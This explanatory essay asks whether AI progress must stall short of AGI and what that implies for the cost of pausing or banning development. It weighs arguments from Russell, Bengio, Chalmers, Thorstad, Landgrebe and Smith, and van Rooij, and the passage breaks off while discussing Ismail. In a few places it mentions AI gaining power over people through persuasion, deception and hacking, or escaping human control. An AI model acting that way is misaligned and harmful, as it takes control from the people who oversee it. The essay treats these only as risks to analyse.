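# Will AI progress stall before AGI, and what would that mean for the cost of halting development?

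## What is the argument that links a stall in AI progress to the cost of halting it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human experts at essentially every cognitive task. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, politicians and company heads want development to stop or slow down, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control. Their opponents point to the medicines, discoveries and economic growth that a stop would delay or prevent. People have argued for even longer about whether machines can reach AGI at all.

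The two quarrels meet in an argument about cost. If AGI is impossible, a deliberate halt cannot deprive the world of it, and people lose only whatever lesser progress remained to be made. No canonical statement of this argument seems to exist. The following version is a reconstruction from points that several authors make separately:

1. AGI is either possible or impossible.
2. If AGI is impossible, AI progress must level off somewhere below it.
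3. In that case a halt forgoes only the gains between the level AI has reached when the halt begins and the level at which progress would have stopped.
4. So if AGI is impossible, the cost of a halt has a limit.
5. If AGI is possible, a halt forgoes more, perhaps far more, but it may also avert a catastrophe.

Anyone who accepts all five steps should worry less about the cost of a halt the more firmly they believe AGI is impossible. A halt here means deliberately stopping the development of more capable AI, temporarily or permanently. People could keep using the systems they already have.

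### What counts as AGI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes AGI as a level of capability at which an AI is "as good as, or better than, a human expert" at basically any cognitive task, except those that require physical action. This definition doesn't depend on how the machine does the task or whether it is conscious. Some people who call AGI impossible mean that a machine could never truly understand anything, or never think the way people do. Even if they are right, machines could still outperform every human expert, in which case these people would learn nothing from step 2 about where progress ends.

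Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a stricter standard in a written statement for the US Senate. It requires machines to match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension, and again leaves out sentience. It is easier to believe that AI will never meet a stricter standard, but more capable systems can also fall short of it. An AI that failed in a single dimension would not be AGI by Russell's standard, even if it could transform an economy or do a great deal of damage.

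### Ceilings, exhausted methods and lulls

People use the word "plateau" for at least three situations, and a halt would cost something different in each.

A ceiling is a level of capability that AI can never exceed. The claim that AGI is impossible sounds like a claim about a ceiling, though whether it strictly implies that progress will level off is partly a mathematical question. Progress can also stop for good without reaching a ceiling, for instance because nobody will pay for the remaining improvements. The stalling point is the level at which progress stops for good, or which it approaches ever more slowly. Estimating the cost of a halt requires knowing the stalling point, because that is where AI would have ended up if development had continued.

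AI progress could continue by other methods even if one method stops producing gains. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025 that 76% of the 475 AI researchers it surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question concerned only that route, so the result doesn't show that experts expect a ceiling on AI progress. A researcher could doubt scaling and still expect AGI by another route within ten years. The survey is also nearly two years old.

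There are also lulls, stretches of little or no progress that later end. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes two. Early work on machine learning and machine translation disappointed its backers, and the first AI bubble burst in the late 1960s. A second bubble grew in the 1980s around commercial programs called expert systems, and it burst too. During the "AI winter" that followed, researchers did the early work on what became deep learning, the technique behind the advances that began around 2011. An observer during that winter would have had trouble telling it from a permanent stall.

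Lulls can come from a shortage of data, chips, energy or money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will slow progress or flatten it by 2030, and equally plausible that progress will continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay against a pause, wolajacy (2026) argues that only a surge of investment and the steady improvement of chips are driving AI forward, and that a pause would scare off investors and so "probably equals an AI winter". If so, even a short halt could delay AI by years. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell put the chance that the AI bubble will burst at 75% and hoped for a decade of respite, but he still expected someone to build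 AGI eventually. He was forecasting a lull, which doesn't support step 2. A halt during a lull gives up little until the lull would have ended, and from then on it gives up as much as any other halt.

### Four kinds of halt

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the commentator Ed Zitron complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that nobody had given "a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means". The complaint applies to much of the debate, because proposals under similar names would give up very different things. Four kinds are worth separating:

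- A permanent ban has no end date. It forgoes every gain that AI would still have made. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* treats something close to it as a proposal that may become mainstream as AI grows more capable.
- A pause of fixed length ends on a set day. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023 which, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain, asked for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4 and left other research alone.
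- A conditional halt begins only when AI reaches a stated threshold of capability or risk. If progress stalls below the threshold, the halt never begins.
- A slower pace lets development continue at a reduced rate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in the essay that set off the September debate, and The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* lists the heads of rival companies among his supporters.

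Some proposed halts would start at once and end only when certain conditions are met. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt backs a prohibition on superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at essentially every cognitive task) until scientists agree that it can be made safe and the public consents. Such a halt could last a year or for ever, so its cost is harder to bound than that of one that starts only if a condition is met. Proposals also differ in what they would ban. *Why a research ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues for outlawing research into more efficient algorithms as well as the training of large models, because a breakthrough might let people train dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware.

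### Gross cost, net value and expected cost

The gross cost of a halt is the benefits it forgoes plus the cost of enforcing it, not counting the harm it averts. Enforcement could be a large part of that cost. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The net value of a halt is the harm it averts minus its gross cost. Bengio reasons in these terms when he says that faster medical progress isn't worth a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to slow down and cure cancer a bit later.

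Nobody knows whether AGI is possible, so both quantities have to be expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value in each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, the owner of a café beside a football ground must decide tonight whether to open tomorrow, when there is a 30% chance of a match. The café would earn £1,000 on a match day and £100 otherwise, so closing forgoes an expected 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = £370. Closing also means hiring shutters for £20, whether or not there is a match, so its expected gross cost is £390.

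However, match crowds sometimes wreck the place. Suppose a match day carries a one in ten chance of £20,000 in damage. Closing then prevents an expected £2,000 of damage if there is a match and none if there isn't, so its expected benefit is 0.3 × 2,000 = £600. Subtracting the £390 expected cost of closing leaves £210, so an owner who cares only about the average result should close. There will probably be no match, in which case the owner will have lost £120 without preventing any damage. With these figures, closing is the better choice whenever the chance of a match is above about 11%.

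In the comparison, a match stands for the possibility of AGI. The sums are invented and are not estimates for AI, where people disagree about every corresponding number, but the example shows how a precaution can be worth taking even for someone who thinks the outcome it guards against is unlikely. The argument fails for an owner who is certain that there will be no match, since that owner has no reason to close, however little closing costs.

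### Who has reason to use the argument

Supporters of a halt can use the argument with people who think AGI is a fantasy. If such a person objects that a halt would throw away a golden age, supporters can reply that, on the objector's own view, no such golden age is coming, and a halt would sacrifice only some further improvement in existing tools. It is uncertain how many people hold the view in its strict form. In *AI*, a talk to fellow researchers on AI safety, Russell (2024) remarked that almost no one thinks AI beyond human capabilities is impossible, though one would least expect to find sceptics in such an audience.

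Sceptics can use the same reasoning to argue against a halt, because if progress is going to stall by itself, a halt prevents nothing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such views, describes a common pattern in which someone declares a development impossible and concludes that preparing for it is unnecessary. The survey treats this as a mistake, since much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. It is one-sided, in that it sorts sceptical arguments by the error each supposedly commits, but the pattern it describes is real. A clear example is *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a blog post by an AI researcher from the years of GPT-4. The researcher believed that progress in language models was stalling, that they would never be able to act on their own in the world, and that a pause would therefore give up benefits for no gain in safety.

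The author proposed testing whether a model could download a 3D graphics program, install it and make a sphere, and doubted that any successor to GPT-4 built along the same lines would manage it. That forecast has held up poorly. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. One commenter had objected at the time that a failure of language models would not put the missing abilities fifty years away, because researchers can try out new designs quickly. In effect, the objection was that the author had mistaken the exhaustion of one method for a stall in AI progress. The author still supported a conditional halt, accepting that developers should probably stop if AI came near dangerous capabilities before safety research was ready.

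### Russell's bus driver

The best-known reply to the sceptics comes from the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, where Russell compares AI researchers who deny that their field can reach its own goals to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff with all of humanity aboard and asks the passengers to trust that the fuel will run out first. He makes the comparison after telling a story about nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when the future of humanity is at stake.

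Russell (2019) used the bus driver again in an article for *The New York Times*, where the link to a halt is more direct. He hoped that researchers would redesign AI so that machines remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. If that failed, he wrote, humanity might have to either curtail AI research and lose its enormous benefits or risk losing control of its own future. The driver was his answer to sceptics who believed they had a third option, which was to carry on as before because superintelligent machines would never arrive.

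Russell's comparison of AI development to a bus heading for a cliff, with a driver who expects the fuel to run out first, is an argument against complacency. One story about Rutherford cannot show how often experts are wrong to call something impossible, but the passengers have reason to worry if they merely doubt the driver's claim. Russell does not discuss what would be lost by braking. The reconstructed argument adds that if the tank really is almost empty, braking gives up only the short distance the bus would still have covered. Sceptics can reject the comparison by denying that further AI progress leads to disaster. When progress would stall matters as much as whether it would, because the disaster could come before the stall.

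In 2019 Russell thought it quite unlikely that AI would succeed within the next few years. More recently, in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said most people he talks to believe there is already too little time to learn how to prevent a loss of control before it happens.

### Which steps are in dispute

AGI is logically either possible or impossible (step 1), but those two branches may not match the two cases of no stall and a stall. Physics might permit AGI while humans never manage to build it, and progress would then stall permanently even though AGI is possible.

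Whether impossibility forces progress to level off (step 2) depends on how one measures capability and on what is impossible. People who agree that progress will level off can still disagree about what a halt would lose (steps 3 and 4), because a limited loss may still be very large. If the stalling point lies far above present AI, a ban could forgo decades of valuable improvement. The cost of enforcement doesn't depend on the stalling point, because the surveillance that Hodak fears would last as long as the ban, even if there were nothing left to discover.

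The sharpest disagreement is about what happens if AGI is possible (step 5). wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, while Bengio finds the prudent course clearly better after weighing risks and benefits. There is also a dispute about what happens if AGI is impossible, where the current argument doesn't count any harm that halting would avert. Bengio points out that AI could become dangerous before it matches every human ability. If it matched the best human AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of copies could speed up the development of still stronger systems. Someone who is sure that AGI is impossible can reply that this faster development would still not produce it. That reply does not address misuse, which is a concern even with models that are not AGI. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released such models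 in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

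## If AGI is impossible, must progress level off before it?

If AGI is impossible and a single number could measure how capable an AI is, progress would have to level off, though perhaps only just short of AGI and perhaps without ever visibly stopping. If AGI requires several separate abilities, its impossibility implies much less about whether progress must level off.

### The proof on a single scale

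Suppose every AI has a capability score and counts as AGI if it scores G or more. Let c(t) be the highest score any AI has reached by time t, and let c₀ be the highest score today. Because c(t) is a record, it never falls, even if people switch off the system that set it. If AGI is impossible, c(t) never reaches G.

A quantity that never falls and never passes a fixed number must converge, which means that it gets as close as one likes to some limit and stays that close. To prove this, let L be the smallest number that c(t) never exceeds. At some time c(t) must exceed any given number below L, however close to L, since otherwise L would not be the smallest. From then on c(t) stays between that number and L, because it cannot fall. So c(t) converges to L, and L is no higher than G.

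Large improvements must also run out. If the record rises by s on n occasions, it rises by at least n × s in total. This total must be less than G − c₀, so n must be less than (G − c₀)/s. If AGI is at 100 and today's best AI is at 60, the record can rise by ten points at most three times, because a fourth rise would bring it to 100. It can rise by one point at most 39 times.

So if AGI is impossible, progress on a single scale must level off. However, the proof allows paths that few people would call a plateau. In the following table, for example, the gap between the best AI and AGI halves every two years.

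| Years from now | Capability | Gap to AGI | 100 ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 40 |

Capability never stops rising in this example. The last ten-point rise ends after four years, but an observer could not say on any later date that progress has ended. The limit is 100, the level of AGI itself, and after twenty years capability is about 0.04 points below it, a gap probably too small for any test to detect. Since capability keeps approaching the level of AGI, it isn't quite right to say that progress must level off somewhere below it.

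The proof limits the number of rises in capability but not the time between them, so it doesn't establish when progress would level off. Capability could stay at 60 for fifty years and then jump to 99. The proof also doesn't establish where the limit lies. Limits of 61 and 99 are both consistent with AGI being impossible, but a permanent halt today, at 60, would give up one point of capability in the first case and 39 in the second.

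The same example exposes a gap in a well-known argument that superintelligence is inevitable. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) lists three assumptions behind this argument, which was made by Harris, a neuroscientist and author. One is that people will continue to improve their machines. The people in the table do so for ever and never reach AGI, so Harris must also assume that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

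### The choice of scale

The last column of the table describes the same AI systems on a different scale. On that scale, capability doubles every two years without end and AGI is infinitely far away. The proof doesn't apply because there is no finite G.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter makes a similar point about chess in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play, but the search is too large to carry out. Programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. If perfect play scores 1 and a program scores I, then 1/(1 − I) grows without limit as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter finds I a more plausible measure of intelligence than 1/(1 − I), since a program just short of perfection is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

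For some practical purposes the stretched scale is the better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the share of tasks that an AI gets right with the average time it works before making a mistake. As the share approaches 100%, the time between mistakes goes to infinity. An AI that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point, but it fails once in a thousand tasks instead of once in a hundred, and someone might leave it unsupervised for the first time. Small gains near a limit can be worth more than large gains far from it. A limit on capability therefore doesn't by itself limit the value lost by halting, although the reconstructed argument assumes it does when it moves from a plateau to a limited cost.

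### When AGI takes several abilities

It is doubtful that a single scale can measure progress toward AGI. The research group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

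Suppose instead that an AI needs two abilities to count as AGI, reasoning and memory, and must score at least 100 on each. Memory can never pass 40, while reasoning starts at 60 and doubles every two years. No system ever becomes AGI, yet reasoning improves without end. The convergence proof still applies to the lower of the two scores, but not to the higher one. So the impossibility of AGI puts a ceiling only on the weakest necessary ability.

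AGI could be impossible even if neither ability had a ceiling of its own. Each ability might pass 100 in some system while no single system passes 100 on both, perhaps because designs that are good for one are bad for the other.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult, which is a lower standard than matching human experts. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. If that zero were permanent, the total could never pass 90%, even if AI surpassed every living mathematician, because mathematics is worth at most 10%. The score could therefore level off while AI kept improving rapidly at most of what people want from it.

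The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that penalise uneven performance, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. On speed, for example, GPT-5's ordinary average is 30%, because it reads, writes and calculates quickly but scores zero on simple reaction times. Its geometric mean, which depends on the product of the scores, is close to zero. On such a measure, one permanently missing ability could keep the total very low even if everything else improved.

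But abilities aren't entirely separate, and a sceptic could argue that a missing ability holds back the rest. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives an example from computing. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can be sped up and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Similarly, an AI that couldn't form lasting memories might prove theorems but fail at any project that depends on months of experience. Whether the impossibility of AGI implies a general plateau then depends on which ability is missing and how many tasks require it. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests that performance may plateau in fields where no such check exists.

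In the extreme case, AGI is impossible only because "true" intelligence is defined to require something like consciousness, whose absence sets no limit on what machines can do. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers avoids such definitions by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He notes that systems whose outputs seem superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

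### Chalmers's argument and the replies to it

AI progress could also level off for good even if AGI is possible, and Chalmers's paper helps explain how. He argues that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a "defeater" intervenes, his term for anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

The argument's first premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that they will soon improve it until it is more intelligent than any human. The third is that this AI will design a better one, which will do the same, until some system is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible will reject the first premise. Chalmers defends it by arguing that the brain is a machine people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced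 human intelligence without foresight.

Going from human-level AI to something better relies on "extendible methods", which are ways of creating intelligence that people can easily improve. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible, because beyond some point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. One objection is that humans are already at a limit of possible intelligence, or at a local peak, where no small change would make them more intelligent. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound, and that AI designers aren't confined to small changes.

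Several authors doubt that intelligence can grow without limit. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly lists unlimited expansion of intelligence among five assumptions that he says have no evidence behind them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Walsh, a critic of the idea of runaway self-improvement, suggested there might be a physical upper bound. Hutter describes a mathematical measure of intelligence whose maximum is reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. But a limit on intelligence itself can't be below the level of human experts, since they already exist, so it could rule out superintelligence without ruling out AGI.

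A ceiling below AGI would have to be specific to machines. Ord lists nearer limits that might stop AI from improving itself, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a shortage of training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. Any of these could halt progress below AGI, but most are limits on a particular method, so they produce a permanent stall only if nobody finds another method.

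The last part of Chalmers's argument, in which AI designs ever better AI, depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) objected that a series of increases can reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before, as in the table. Chalmers points out in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the argument stipulates a fixed minimum increase in each generation. This answers the formal objection, but doesn't show that real systems would keep achieving the minimum.

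McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, also holds that no extendible methods exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. P = NP would mean that computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Chalmers replies that getting from human-level AI to something slightly better requires only a small extension of the original method, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

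Thorstad makes a stronger case against the proportionality thesis by disputing the evidence for it. Chalmers had argued that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet it was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that Turing's advantage may not have been small. Later research often yields less for the same effort. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

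Diminishing returns are good evidence that progress will become harder, but they don't show that it will level off. Chalmers illustrates them with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Ord notes that shrinking gains can still add up without limit if they shrink more slowly. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), capability eventually passes any given level, though it takes about 620 generations to double. The two series are identical for the first two generations. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will explode, and the same reasoning applies to a stall.

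Rapid growth doesn't prove that progress will continue, either. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that projected the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its accelerating growth continued. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This dispute is mostly about what happens beyond human level. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that it would then become far more intelligent than humans. Someone could accept all his objections and still expect AGI, so his objections are not evidence that progress will level off before AGI.

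### How AI could stall although AGI is possible

Chalmers's defeaters are the clearest examples of how AI could plateau even if AGI is possible. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest in building more intelligent machines or actively preventing anyone from doing so. A permanent halt would be a form of active prevention. If it succeeded, AI would level off, but that wouldn't show that AGI had been impossible. Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to prevent superintelligence, though he doubted that active prevention could work indefinitely.

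Rising costs could produce the same result without a ban. Thorstad cites an economic review that found research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at their usual rate only because companies devoted far more labour and capital to them. If AI follows this pattern, progress might stall when investors decide that the next improvement isn't worth its price, and anyone willing to pay more could restart it.

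It is not always easy to distinguish "impossible" from "never built". Chalmers concedes that one could describe a resource limit either as preventing people from using a capacity or as a sign that they never had it. If AGI needed more energy than humanity could ever supply, most people would call it impossible in practice. If it needed a tenth of the world's income for twenty years, they probably wouldn't, although the plateau might look the same in both cases.

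### A ceiling below AGI can lie above the danger level

Even a proof that AGI is impossible would not show that AI is safe. Suppose that AI could cause a catastrophe once it scored 85 on the scale used earlier. The AI in the table passes 85 in just under three years, though it never reaches 100. AI that is good at AI research could bring that date forward without raising the highest score AI can reach. Ord considers a case in which AI makes its own development ten times faster but otherwise leaves its course unchanged. At that speed, the AI in the table would pass 85 in less than four months, leaving people far less time to prepare.

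The case is stronger if AGI takes many abilities, because a catastrophe may require only some of them. Bengio mentions persuasion, deception and hacking as ways an AI could gain power over its surroundings. An AI that excelled at all three but could never learn to write a good novel would not be AGI, but that inability would not make anyone safer. Some hazards already arise from systems well below human level. In a survey of scepticism about AI risk, Yampolskiy names crime and armed conflict among the narrow fields where AI could do harm, although such harm would fall far short of ending humanity.

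A sceptic can reply that any catastrophe would require the ability that machines can never acquire. An AI that couldn't adapt its plans over months, for instance, might be unable to overcome people who were trying to stop it. The sceptic then has to say which ability is out of reach and why every dangerous system would need it. The reply is weaker against misuse, because a human accomplice could do what the machine cannot. Unless sceptics can name such an ability, Bengio's warning about AI short of AGI stands, and even a permanent ceiling on AI's abilities may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

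## How strong is the case that AGI is impossible?

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible, and the human brain is good evidence that it isn't. Several authors believe they have a proof or something close to one, but each argument depends on a premise that critics have good reason to reject. Whether people will ever build AGI at a price they are willing to pay is a separate and harder question.

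"Impossible" has several meanings in this debate. Something is logically impossible if it involves a contradiction, as a largest prime number would. It is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would. A task is computationally impossible if no program can do it, or if every program would take absurdly long. Something is practically impossible if nobody can do it with the knowledge and money they have. Practical impossibility can end when someone has a better idea, so an argument that shows only that AGI is practically impossible gives little reason to expect a ceiling on AI progress.

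### A brain too complex to model

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), a second edition that keeps the core argument of the first. The summary on the academic site PhilPeople gives two reasons. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, identifies a further premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, his critique of the first edition. The premise is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.

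Statistical methods learn from samples, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no set of samples can adequately represent a complex system. Averaging the system's past behaviour loses information, and what it does next depends on far more than its last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith add that the errors of any approximate model of such a system grow exponentially. One of their examples is conversation, in which each speaker forms and interprets remarks according to the intentions of the moment.

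Landgrebe and Smith call this impossibility mathematical and compare it to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They argue that no known mathematics can model a complex system, and infer that none ever will. That inference has little support. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. In the book, he and Landgrebe write that leaders in the field have ruled out such a revolution, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton could have said the same about calculus. He also notes that a textbook on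 complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

The premise about emulation is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies a system's internal steps, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a schoolchild without copying how the child works them out. If simulation is enough for AGI, it may not matter that nobody can model the brain.

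Landgrebe and Smith think a machine that replaces people in complex tasks needs exact predictions. In discussing self-driving cars, they call for the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and Rapaport argues that people constantly act on partial, imperfect models of the world. Exponentially growing errors also matter much less if predictions can be updated, because a driver who can't predict the traffic ten minutes ahead can still watch the road and correct course.

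So the argument shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with present mathematics. It also gives little idea of where AI would stall. Landgrebe and Smith argue against the possibility of AGI, not of AI that performs particular tasks, and in a passage Rapaport quotes, they expect society to face the challenge of finding new occupations for people whose work is taken over by machines. If they are right, AI will stall before AGI but may first become capable enough to replace many workers, so halting development could still mean giving up large benefits.

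### Learning as an intractable problem

A proof would be more persuasive than an appeal to what mathematicians can't yet do, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle, but claim that creating it by machine learning is intractable. The time or data required would grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations an AI must handle that no realistic amount would be enough. For example, if the work doubles with every extra bit in the description of a situation, a 100-bit description requires about 10³⁰ steps.

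The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. Let s be a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B the set of possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that a person might show in s. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, below some maximum size, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

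The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If a person might do any of ten things out of a thousand, a random choice would succeed 1% of the time, and the program must do slightly better. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible.

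The authors call this task AI-by-Learning, and they compare it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. The proof then goes as follows:

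1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its inputs as situations and its answers as human behaviour.
3. Run the method many times on samples, and test the resulting programs on new samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If none does, almost certainly no such program exists.
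5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So the method in step 1 cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 2. The method in step 1 only has to learn human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to almost any data that a computer could generate efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on such data. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a simple program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

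Guerzhoy points out that one could replace AGI in the proof with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that nobody can train a program to do this, although researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell light images from dark ones. Both tasks are learnable because their data have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Human behaviour also has structure; for example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

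Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so that human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Learning may become much easier if the data include what people write down along the way. Without those notes, the task can become unreasonable, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key, which another person couldn't do either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, so the question remains open. The objection has since appeared in the journal that published the original paper.

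Even if the proof were sound, it would not fully settle whether AGI is possible, because it treats any behaviour that no person would show as an error. By that standard, a chess program could fail by finding a better move than any human would play, although such a move would be no obstacle to AGI.

Van Rooij and colleagues also predict a low ceiling for AI. They write that its performance "cannot scale up" and that even much better systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But language models learn to predict the next word in human-written text, and they do so far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously, which is a fair criticism of many tests. But their theorem requires a system to do only slightly better than chance, and a system can do that while making mistakes that no person would make.

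A looser argument from complexity is that AI will never do much better than people at real tasks, because both face the same intractable problems. The essayist Gwern replies that AI could use more resources than people, and that even a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns. In any case, a limit that applies equally to people and machines couldn't keep AI below human level.

### Gödel's theorem

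In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system F is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic, and has rules that a computer could apply, then there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. He constructed G so that it in effect states that F cannot prove it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that G is true, so no computer program can reproduce human mathematical insight. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists this argument among the challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer.

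The standard reply is that a mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. If F were complicated enough to reproduce a person's reasoning, perhaps nobody could know that it was consistent, and human reasoning may well contain contradictions. Without that knowledge, a mathematician can establish only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too.

This is the strongest kind of computational claim, because it concerns what no program could do in any amount of time. But a machine that lacked this one form of insight might still match human experts at almost everything else. The limit would also apply only to ordinary computers. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose thinks human thought may be a kind of computation that such computers cannot perform. A different sort of machine might be able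 to perform it.

### A theorem about a game

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a proof that superhuman AGI cannot exist, but its assumptions nearly guarantee that result. Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that does better than a representative human in at least one game, never does worse than that human in any game, and never plays below the human average. The proof assumes that the human can read the AI's source code during play and always chooses the best response to its strategy, and that the AI cannot copy or predict the human's mind.

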